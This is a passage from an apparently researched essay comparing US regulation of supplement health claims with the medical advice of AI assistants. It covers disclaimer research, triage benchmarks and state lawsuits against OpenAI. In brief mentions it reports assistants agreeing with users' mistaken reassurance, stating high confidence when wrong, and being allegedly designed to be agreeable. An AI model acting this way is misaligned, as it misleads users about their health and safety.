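The results for the FDA are less encouraging. Pieter Cohen and colleagues bought 27 supplements at least six months after companies had recalled them for containing hidden drugs, and found that 18 still contained one (*Presence of Banned Drugs in Dietary Supplements Following FDA Recalls*, 2014). In 2022, Cohen and other colleagues followed up 31 supplements that the FDA had sent warning letters about. The makers had recalled only one, and nine were still on sale an average of six years later. Five of those nine contained at least one prohibited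 ingredient. Companies may comply more often with letters about claims than with these letters about ingredients, because a label is easier to change than a formula. But if letters often fail to remove illegal stimulants, which are more dangerous than exaggerated claims, they probably sometimes fail for claims too.

Nobody seems to have measured well how many false claims the threat of an FTC case prevents, but simple arithmetic suggests the threat is weak. Suppose a false claim earns a company $1 million a year, and the chance of a case in any year is one in 10,000. The penalty would have to be more than $10 billion to outweigh the gain on average. Large advertisers face a much higher chance of a case. If their chance is one in ten, a penalty of more than $10 million would be enough, but since *AMG* a first case may bring no penalty.

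Those who think a few cases can have a wide effect would say that law works mostly by guiding companies that aren't sued. Lawyers read the agencies' decisions and tell companies what evidence they need. Villafranco and Bond, who advise the industry, used four decisions from 2009 to tell companies which claims carry a high risk. They also observe that private lawsuits almost always follow when the FTC announces a case, so a case can cost a company much more than the FTC collects. The drop in crude weight-loss claims suggests that sellers or publishers respond when a rule is clear and the FTC backs it with some lawsuits.

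This seems right for companies with a valuable brand, a legal department and assets to lose, but much less convincing for the rest of the market. In the federal inspectors' 2012 study, a fifth of the supplements carried disease claims that the FDA had plainly banned twelve years earlier. In June 2026 the FTC sued Amare Global, which sells products such as Kids Happy Juice, for allegedly claiming that its supplements could treat depression, anxiety and ADHD. The company's former chief science officer was already under an FTC order against unsupported health claims, and the FTC asked a court to hold him and the company in contempt. If the allegations are true, even an order naming him did not deter him. At the 2024 meeting that Wolff describes, people from the industry complained about a lack of enforcement against "bad actors" but could not agree on what to do.

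Even established companies may not respond until a case is over. Prevagen was nationally advertised and had a known maker, the kind of product that selective enforcement should reach, but its claims continued for more than twelve years after the FDA's first letter.

A handful of large companies make the leading AI assistants, so regulators could easily identify whom to sue, and one case would get the attention of the other companies. In that respect, selective enforcement should work better than it has for 100,000 supplements. Writing the court order would be harder. The judge in the Prevagen case could ban eight listed statements and anything similar, but an assistant that gives bad advice about memory loss may word it differently each time.

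## Do disclaimers protect people?

A regulator that cannot check every claim or sue every seller can still require disclaimers. Supplements carry a notice that the FDA has not evaluated their claims, and qualified health claims carry wording about how weak the evidence is. AI assistants give a similar disclaimer when they tell users that they are not doctors, though they now do this much less often. Experiments on labels suggest that people mostly overlook the general notice on supplements, but that blunt wording about very poor evidence has some effect.

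### The notice on supplements

Three researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital reviewed 11 studies of how consumers respond to supplement disclaimers. They found that people mostly ignore the disclaimers and wrongly believe that the government vouches for supplements, according to Tufts Health and Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*. The trade magazine MM+M reports that the disclaimer did not change how safe people thought a supplement was, compared with control groups. Many people dismissed it as legal protection for the company.

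However, people thought a product was safer if the FDA had approved it. They seem to care whether the agency has checked a product, but the notice doesn't make them realize that it hasn't. Someone who assumes that every product in a pharmacy has been approved may think the notice applies only to an advertising claim.

The notice is about whether the FDA has reviewed the claim and whether the product treats disease, so perceived safety is not an ideal test of it. A better test would show people the same claim with and without the notice and ask what they expect the product to do. Assadourian and colleagues asked the right question in their 2025 label surveys but did not vary the notice.

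FDA rules require the notice on every panel of the label that has a structure/function claim, either beside the claim or linked to it by a symbol such as an asterisk. In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (December 11, 2025), the agency said it would stop enforcing this "each panel" requirement for now and would probably propose removing it. It cited label clutter and unnecessary cost, and acknowledged that it had "rarely, if ever, enforced this requirement". The notice must still appear somewhere on the label, with a link from each claim. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have proposed the change.

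If the FDA hardly ever enforced the requirement, companies had little to fear from the agency. They were more worried about private lawsuits over where the notice was placed. NutraIngredients' *FDA considers rulemaking and enforcement discretion on DSHEA disclaimer* (2025) quotes a letter of November 24, 2025, in which an industry representative told officials that a public statement would signal to judges that they should put such cases on hold. In May, the Council for Responsible Nutrition (2026), a trade group, petitioned the FDA to go further by requiring one boxed notice per label and declaring that the change applies retroactively and blocks private suits.

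HealthDay's *FDA may reduce how often supplement warnings appear on labels* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, thought the change could let companies make the disclaimer harder to notice. The health department replied that it would not be harder to find and that more Americans are paying attention to labels. People mostly ignored the disclaimer anyway, so moving it will probably do little harm. But the fact that they ignored it also casts doubt on Congress's 1994 decision to let sellers make these claims without review, partly because buyers would learn from the label that the claims had not been reviewed.

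### Grading the evidence

The wording on qualified health claims is harder to get right because it must convey how good the evidence is. FTC researchers tested whether it does in a 2005 working paper. About two-thirds of consumers overestimated or underestimated how certain the science was, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet (2005).

The FDA ran a larger test, *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, from March to May 2007. It used an online panel and planned for 7,440 adults, at least 60 for each of 124 combinations of product and label. Each person saw the front of one label and could click to see the back. The claims ranged from level A, which meets the standard for an authorized health claim, to level D, which has the weakest support. Some labels had the FDA's wording about the evidence, some had a letter grade like those on a school report card, and some made the claim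 with no qualification.

The table shows how wording and grades changed people's average ratings of supplements, compared with the same claim without a qualification. People rated the strength of the evidence from 1 to 5. "Benefit" is how likely they thought the product was to reduce the risk of the disease named in the claim, and "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

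| Claim and level | Evidence: wording | Evidence: grade | Benefit: wording | Benefit: grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega-3 and heart disease (B) | +0.31 (n.s.) | +0.52 | −0.20 (n.s.) | +0.54 |
| Olive oil fats and heart disease (C) | −0.68 (n.s.) | −1.13 | −0.08 (n.s.) | +0.37 (n.s.) |
| Green tea and breast cancer (D) | −1.32 | −1.62 | −1.20 | +0.31 (n.s.) |
| Green tea and prostate cancer (D) | −0.69 (n.s.) | −1.02 | −1.17 | +0.05 (n.s.) |

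For omega-3, the B-level wording did not lower people's opinion of the evidence, and a grade of B raised it. This may be because a B is a good mark at school. The official wording for this claim, "supportive, but not conclusive research", also starts with a word that sounds like praise.

Disclaimers can also lower people's opinion of the evidence without changing how much they expect the product to help, which is the belief that would lead them to buy it. A grade of D cut the evidence ratings for green tea by more than a point but left the expected benefit about the same. Similarly, C-level wording on food labels lowered the evidence rating by 1.35 points and the benefit rating by only 0.14, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Shoppers might reason that weak evidence is still evidence, or that there is no harm in trying.

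Grades helped people tell the four levels apart on supplements, while wording mostly did not. But *Dissecting qualified health claims*, which also tested a report card, found that consumers used it to judge the quality of the whole product. The FDA study had about 60 people per label, so its individual figures are rough. Still, it seems right in concluding that none of the schemes reliably separated claims that meet the FDA's full standard from those that just miss it, but that they worked better for weak claims.

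Later work on green tea supports the more hopeful part of that conclusion. Berhaupt-Glickstein, Hooker and Hallman (2019), in *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products*, surveyed 1,335 Americans aged 55 and over. Each person read one of the seven versions of the claim that came out of the dispute between the FDA, a tea company and the courts. For half of them, the claim was instead about an invented fruit juice and an invented disease, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from what people already believed.

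On average, people rated the evidence at about 2 on a scale from 0 to 12, which matches the FDA's low opinion of it. More than half had no confidence that the drink would reduce the risk of the disease, and 57% would not buy it. Yet 57% thought drinking it would reduce the risk at least slightly.

The company's disclaimers, which called the evidence "credible but limited" or "not conclusive", led people to rate the evidence more highly and made them more willing to buy than the FDA's did. The court's compromise, now in use, also led to higher ratings of the evidence than the FDA's wording, but it did not significantly increase willingness to buy. The study relied on what people said they would do, and it lacked a comparison group that saw no claim. The wording explained only about 3% of the variation in willingness to buy green tea, while whether people already drank it and had heard of the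 link with cancer explained about 9%.

A disclaimer also has to be where people look. In the survey by Assadourian and colleagues, the fish oil label made people more likely to expect protection from heart attacks, even though it had a qualification in small type on the back.

### The decline of disclaimers in AI answers

American rules set the wording of the disclaimer on supplements, but no similar rule sets the wording of a medical disclaimer for every AI assistant, so companies have largely decided for themselves. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models add one in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. Between February and April 2025, they asked models released from 2022 onward 500 medical questions commonly searched online, repeating each question three times. They counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that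 the model is not a medical professional or is not qualified to give medical advice.

The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to an average of 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Only one model represented 2022, so part of the fall could have come from adding companies that never used many disclaimers. But the rate also fell within each of these four companies:

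| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022): 26.3% | GPT-4.5 (2025): 0% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023): 6% | Grok 3 (2025): 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024): 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025): 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024): 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025): 1.8% |

The models rarely added disclaimers where a mistake would be most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Across all the models, the rate was 14.1% for symptoms and treatment, 4.8% for emergencies and 2.5% for drug safety.

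Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images and reported that the share of outputs with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of only four models from that year, still added a disclaimer for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin images.

Models that read the images more accurately tended to add fewer disclaimers. The researchers consider this a safety concern, because even an accurate model can be wrong and a confident answer gives the user no reason to check it. The correlation may exist only because newer models are both more accurate and less likely to add disclaimers. Companies may also have thought a better model needed fewer warnings, which would be reasonable up to a point.

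The study has two limits that matter more. The researchers used the models through developer interfaces, so they did not count notices that consumer apps display outside the answer. They also did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a reminder that the assistant is not one. The models are well over a year old, and the disclaimer rate for current assistants could be quite different.

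The study measured what models wrote, not how users reacted, so it cannot show that the decline harmed anyone. If people treat "I am an AI" the way they treat the notice on a vitamin bottle, losing it may not matter much, but a warning inside an answer is harder to miss than one on the back of a package. Users presumably know that they are talking to a machine. They may not know whether a given answer is likely to be wrong, and a general disclaimer doesn't help them judge that.

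### What a disclaimer is worth in court

A disclaimer can help a company legally if it changes how people understand the whole message. The nasal strip seller described earlier could avoid an implied claim about sleep apnea by putting a clear disclaimer beside its snoring claim.

Judges in some private lawsuits have accepted much less. The Council for Responsible Nutrition relies on *Whiteside v. Kimberly-Clark*, a 2024 federal appeals court decision about baby wipes. The court held that "the presence of an asterisk alone puts a consumer on notice" of qualifications elsewhere on the label, and that a buyer could not prove deception when the label had both the asterisk and the explanation. Trial judges have applied similar reasoning to supplements. One wrote that a buyer cannot "ignore the asterisk, and claim he has been misled".

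Judges in cases about disclaimers ask what a reasonable consumer would understand, and they can decide that from the label without a survey. In the research, however, most people ignore disclaimers. A company can therefore win because of a disclaimer that few of its customers read.

A disclaimer is much weaker when the rest of the message contradicts it. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) describes how the website of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, stated that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved it and that it should not replace clinical care. The same site promoted its "therapeutic solutions" and pointed out that traditional care is not always available when people need it. *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* (Athni, 2026) describes a more recent example, Doctronic, which markets its product as an "AI doctor"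 while stating that it is unlicensed and does not practice medicine or give medical advice. If the FTC judged that advertising by its net impression, the company would have to explain why people would not expect medical advice from an "AI doctor".

A company also cannot choose its product's legal category with a disclaimer. Courts and the FDA infer a product's intended use from all the circumstances, including its design and advertising. The law firm Cooley cites a 1992 case about latex surgeons' gloves, where the court held that a manufacturer's bare denial of intent was not enough. The firm also warns AI companies that a disclaimer may be used against them as evidence that they knew the law. It advises them to build limits into the system instead of relying only on notices such as Character.AI's reminders that its characters are fictional. By the same logic, a notice that an assistant can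 give dangerous advice would make it hard for a company to argue that it had not foreseen the danger.

### The case for specific warnings

People can accept most of this evidence and still want to keep disclaimers. Adding a sentence takes almost no effort, whereas a ban or a clinical trial can be a heavy burden. A disclaimer also leaves the choice to the user. Someone who cannot see a doctor until next month may reasonably prefer an uncertain answer now to no answer, if they know it is uncertain. The court in *Pearson* similarly preferred more information to a ban.

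They can also argue that the experiments mostly show that one kind of disclaimer fails. The supplement notice is the same on every bottle, whether the claim is nearly proven or absurd, so it gives readers no reason to treat products differently. The D-level wording on green tea gave people unwelcome information about a particular claim, and it lowered their expectations.

An AI assistant could tailor warnings much more closely than a label can, because it can respond to what the user has just told it. If someone who takes a blood thinner asks about ibuprofen, the assistant can warn that the two together can cause serious bleeding and suggest calling a pharmacist before taking any. In image tests by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo added a disclaimer for 34% of mammograms overall but for 52% of those in the most suspicious category, which suggests that models can adjust warnings to the case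 at hand.

Sharma and colleagues recommend matching disclaimers to the seriousness of the question, but also including one in every medical answer. The second recommendation seems likely to undermine the first, since users who see a warning on every answer about a stuffy nose may learn to skip the one about chest pain. The strongest argument for a standing notice is that it still appears when the model fails to detect a danger, such as a drug interaction, and so gives no specific warning.

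## How good is the medical advice of AI assistants?

A missing warning does little harm if the advice is nearly always right. AI assistants seem to be right much more often in some tests than in others. In OpenAI's own comparison, doctors rated ChatGPT's answers to health questions above answers that other doctors wrote. But in a test published in February 2026, about half of the answers that ChatGPT's health feature gave about emergencies recommended an appointment within a day or two instead of a trip to the emergency department.

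### How many people ask

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health or wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The company's own count includes people who want help with insurance or healthier habits, so fewer are asking for what a doctor would call medical advice. OpenAI also mentions billions of health messages a week. Even if only one in 100,000 answers were dangerous, a billion answers would include 10,000 dangerous ones.

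People outside OpenAI have built health chatbots on its models. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* (Chu, Modi and colleagues, 2025) found 1,055 of them in OpenAI's online store in September 2024, with over 360,000 conversations in total. More than half used a title such as "doctor", "nurse" or "therapist" in their name or description. The researchers asked the ten most popular ones for research showing that they were safe, and none could cite any. A chatbot may not have access to its maker's safety research, so this is weak evidence that none existed.

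Assistants can also draw on more information about each user than before. In July 2026, OpenAI began letting US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

### Graded conversations

Models now do so well on medical exam questions that the scores barely help to show which model is better, so developers grade conversations instead. OpenAI published the best-known test of this kind, HealthBench, in 2025. It consists of 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors wrote about 48,000 criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against these criteria, and it agreed with doctors' grading about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

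OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives scores out of 100 for several versions of the test. "Consensus" uses criteria that several doctors agreed on, "Hard" uses the most difficult conversations, and "Professional" covers questions from clinicians.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
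| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Long answers can satisfy more criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the Professional version, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to about 64.7.

These scores are not percentages of correct answers. The same model scores 95.5 on one version and 36.6 on another, mostly because the versions use different criteria and conversations. OpenAI thinks the original test is approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences between leading models reflect the grading more than the advice, and recommends the Professional version for measuring further progress. However, that version tests how well models help clinicians rather than the public.

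Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on the Professional version when OpenAI introduced it in April 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, which is a reason for caution. But about a third of the test conversations came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*.

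OpenAI made a similar comparison for typical health conversations. A panel of doctors reviewed 3,500 responses and preferred those from GPT-5.5 Instant, then available to free users, to those from other doctors. The model also missed fewer signs of serious illness. OpenAI also reports that the share of health answers its software flagged for possible factual errors fell by 71% in two months. It did not give the starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%.

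*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, built by university researchers, that grades medical decisions instead of prose. It uses 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 physicians rated the benefit or harm of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. In tests from mid-2026, following a system's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Tools made for clinicians, which search medical sources before answering, did best. All the models did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the answer.

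These results suggest that leading models can write better answers than many doctors when the problem is clearly described. The results don't show how well the models advise ordinary users, who may not know which facts matter.

### The dispute over emergencies

The February test examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had introduced the month before. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied details such as race, sex and what relatives thought of the symptoms, which produced 960 answers. Three doctors had decided how urgent each case was on a four-step scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

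ChatGPT Health rated clear emergencies as less urgent than the doctors did in 33 of 64 answers (52%). It rated patients who could safely stay at home as too urgent in 83 of 128 answers (65%), usually by recommending a routine appointment. It did much better on patients who needed to see a doctor within weeks, with 93% of its answers correct.

The 52% comes from only four descriptions, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, the model's answer mentioned that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but played this down because he was "still speaking in full sentences". The model made no such errors in 128 answers about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. It seems to have had trouble when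 a patient looked fairly well but could soon get much worse.

The test also required the model to pick one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this mattered. They gave the same 60 descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also rewrote the descriptions in the way a patient might talk, without changing the facts. For the four emergency descriptions, the error rate depended heavily on the format:

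| Description | Form of answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Ordinary prose | 35% |
| In a patient's words | Ordinary prose | 50% |
| In a patient's words | One of four letters | 21% |

The prose answers help explain many of these "errors". For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then had to convert each prose answer, including their own, to a single letter. They often chose the letter for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. About 60% of all the prose answers gave advice that depended on something the user still had to check or report.

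The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in general. But the replication doesn't show that the advice is safe, since it tested the underlying models rather than ChatGPT Health, and most of the models' asthma answers without measurements were rated too low in every format. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers did not agree that this asthma case needed the emergency department. If he is right, the models made little error, but if the original doctors are right, leading models share a serious weakness. Justice Holmes faced the same problem with patent medicines in 1911, when he doubted that a court could judge a claim on which doctors disagreed.

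AI assistants still miss emergencies in more recent tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, examined answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 answers about high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The rates are rough because there were so few answers, but they suggest that some assistants understate urgency more often than others.

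Users cannot rely on an assistant's stated confidence to spot its errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots understated 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They reported high confidence in about 96% of all ratings, so their stated confidence was almost no help in telling correct ratings from wrong ones.

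### What people do with the advice

An AI assistant's medical advice helps only if the user supplies the right facts and then acts on the advice. In a randomized study of about 1,300 participants, led by researchers at Oxford, the models did well when the researchers gave them the cases directly, but people who used the same models did much worse. The models dated from 2024, and current ones may be better at drawing out missing facts, so the size of the gap could now be quite different.

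Doctors also fail to make full use of an assistant. Wu and colleagues had 101 American physicians work through several cases and randomly varied whether they could use AI on each one. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their decisions, but they often left out the model's good suggestions and scored lower than many AI systems did alone. On average, they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the model. If trained doctors overlook good advice, patients probably do too, although patients have less reason to think they know better than the model.

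Some evidence also comes from real clinics. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that an assistant built on OpenAI's models reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment at Penda Health, a primary care provider in Kenya. Clinicians used the assistant while treating patients, so the result does not show how well it would work for patients using it on their own.

Connecting AI assistants to medical records could partly solve the problem of missing facts. In the February test, adding lab results and other measurements raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 55% to 78%. For example, it told a man with a mild sore throat to see a doctor in 13 of 16 answers based on symptoms alone, but in none of the answers when the description included a negative strep test.

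However, more data about the patient did not help with the emergencies, and in one case it made the answers worse. A 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 answers when he described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when he added normal blood test results. Blood tests have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line. OpenAI has released several models since then and reports better results on mental health, so this failure may be gone.

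### Compared with the alternatives

People without a doctor may have to choose between an assistant, a web search and doing nothing. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases. Even the worst system they tested did better. These patients had already seen a doctor who thought they needed a specialist, so doing nothing would probably be less dangerous for an average user with a cough. Still, the comparison suggests that an imperfect answer can help a lot when someone can't get a better one.

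According to a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, described in GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), the growing use of chatbots reflects poor access to care, not just a taste for the technology. If so, an assistant that refused to discuss symptoms would lead some people to see a doctor but leave others without any medical advice.

Online symptom checkers, which lead the user through questions, are another alternative. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* tested two of them and ChatGPT in 2023 on the details of 37 emergency department patients. Ada's advice was unsafe for 14% of patients, WebMD's for 19%, ChatGPT 3.5's for 41% and ChatGPT 4.0's for 22%. The gap between ChatGPT 4.0 and the symptom checkers is only one to three patients. Both ChatGPT models are now very old, and 4.0 was already a large improvement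 on 3.5.

Good comparisons with web search are harder to find. In *Understanding the concerns and choices of public when using large language models* (2024), users thought chatbots might be more accurate and convenient than search engines, but this was only their impression. The same study found that people with medical knowledge were more likely to notice made-up information. Search engines now give generated advice too. Çıtak (2026) reports that a *Guardian* investigation found inaccurate health answers in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and that Google removed some of them.

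Many uses of AI assistants carry less risk than deciding whether to go to hospital. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a blog post from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), criticizes ChatGPT's judgment of urgency but lists summarizing test results and preparing questions for an appointment among the uses of such tools. Someone who brings the right questions to a short appointment may get better care, and a test of how well an assistant handles emergencies would not measure this benefit.

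### Which errors resemble a health claim

The rules for health claims deal with sellers who promise a benefit they cannot support. Assistants can make the same mistake, but they also make other kinds. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Example | Does it resemble an unsupported health claim? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of benefit | "Fish oil will prevent a heart attack" | Yes |
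| Missed urgency | Telling someone with ketoacidosis to see a doctor tomorrow | No, since the answer promises no benefit |
| Omission | Recommending grapefruit without asking about a medicine it interacts with | Partly, since leaving out a risk can make a claim misleading |
| Wrong dose | Suggesting a suitable painkiller at twice the safe dose | Partly, since the benefit is real but the instructions are dangerous |
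| Poor fit | Giving a standard healthy diet to someone with kidney disease | No, since the advice may be sound for most people |
| Agreeing with the user | Accepting a relative's view that chest pain is nothing serious | No, since the user supplied the mistaken idea |

False statements of benefit are probably most common on subjects where the internet is full of them, such as supplements and alternative treatments. There is less evidence on these statements than on urgency. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports one test in which evaluators rated a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek "highly problematic". This broad rating can cover several kinds of error, so it does not show how often the assistants promised a benefit that does not exist.

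Studies of diet advice show that an answer can fail without containing a false claim. *When the Algorithm Becomes the Dietitian* (Dergaa, Ben Othman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that tested knowledge and advice separately. Accuracy on the knowledge test was 84%, but when 30 dietitians judged advice for particular situations, they considered the various criteria fully met in only 7.5% to 38% of ratings. These results are not directly comparable, since an accurate answer can still fall short of "fully met", but they show that knowing facts about nutrition is much easier than giving complete advice to a particular person.

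Omissions seem to be the most dangerous kind of error. In the study by Wu and colleagues, more than 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something important rather than recommendations of something harmful. An official who checked every sentence of such an answer for scientific support might find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, the official would have to know what a good doctor would have added for that patient.

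Agreement with the user is harder to measure, because a good assistant should sometimes change its advice when it learns something new. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested one narrow form of it by adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the share of answers that changed rose from 3% to 13%, though nearly all of the changed answers were still medically acceptable. The remark had no significant effect in clear cases. But each test was a single message, so the study did not measure how the assistant would respond if a worried user kept asking for reassurance.

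## Does truth-in-advertising law reach what an AI assistant says?

US advertising law applies to statements that promote something, so it usually doesn't cover an answer that misses an emergency. Whether it applies depends more on whether someone is using the answer to sell something than on how dangerous the answer is. The invented examples in this table all concern memory loss, but the law treats them very differently.

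| Situation | Example | Case under advertising law |
|---|---|---|
| A company describes its own assistant | "Doctor-level advice on memory loss, day or night" | Strong |
| A seller's chatbot promotes the seller's products | A supplement maker's chatbot tells a visitor that its pills improve memory | Strong |
| A general assistant makes a paid recommendation | The assistant suggests the pills, and the maker pays for the placement or the sale | Unsettled |
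| A general assistant answers and no seller pays | The assistant repeats a claim about the pills that it learned from the internet | Weak |

### Claims about the assistant

A company that advertises "doctor-level" advice is making a factual claim about a product, so the FTC can apply its ordinary deception test. It applied that test to DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot drafted documents and gave advice as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the results. Under an order from January 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. According to the FTC's case summary, the company also cannot claim without evidence to replace any professional service, which would include a doctor's.

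The FTC only needed to prove that the company lacked support for its claim, not that any particular piece of legal advice was wrong, which makes such cases much easier than cases about individual answers. The FTC also acted against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025).

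Texas brought a similar case about medical software in 2024. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a product that summarized patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is a made-up statement in a model's output.) The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure in its advertising. The definition matters because a company can lower its rate of "severe" errors by counting fewer errors as severe.

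OpenAI has a study comparing ChatGPT's written answers with those of doctors. It would need a study of this kind to advertise that doctors preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of other doctors. The study would not be enough if the advertisement also implied that asking ChatGPT is as good as seeing a doctor, because a doctor can examine the patient and ask about things the patient did not think to mention.

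A disclaimer that contradicts the broader claim would not stop that claim from being deceptive. In an example from the FTC staff's health guidance, an app's description says that a phone's flashing lights will clear up acne, then adds in the same type that the app is "for entertainment purposes only". FTC staff consider this disclaimer ineffective.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

State attorneys general have used this kind of claim to bring medical answers into court indirectly. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice, among other harms, according to a summary by EPIC (2026), a privacy group. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is suing under its consumer protection law, as well as for negligence and on other grounds, and wants penalties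 of up to $10,000 per violation.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, then abused that trust, for example by giving them dangerous medical advice (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). California sued in November, also alleging deceptive safety claims (KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

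OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuit by saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. It also said it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

In these suits, a bad medical answer can serve as evidence that what OpenAI said about ChatGPT was false. The states can therefore avoid the hardest legal question, which is whether the answer is itself an advertisement. But "safe" is vague, and OpenAI can argue that no reasonable person takes it to mean "never wrong". Among billions of health messages a week, lawyers could find terrible answers even from an assistant that was much better than the alternatives. The states would have a stronger case if they could show how often such answers occurred and what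 OpenAI knew about them.

Florida's most important allegation may therefore be about concealment. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Deception law covers important omissions, so if Florida can prove this, it would not have to rely on the word "safe".

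The FTC has been gathering similar information about companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test these chatbots for harm to children and what they tell users and parents about the risks. The FTC can demand such information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, so the orders were not accusations.

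### A seller's own chatbot

If a supplement company puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, the answers are probably advertising. FTC staff use "advertising" to mean any method of increasing interest in or demand for a product, including digital content. The seller can't excuse a false claim by saying it didn't know what the chatbot would write, because the seller's intent doesn't matter.

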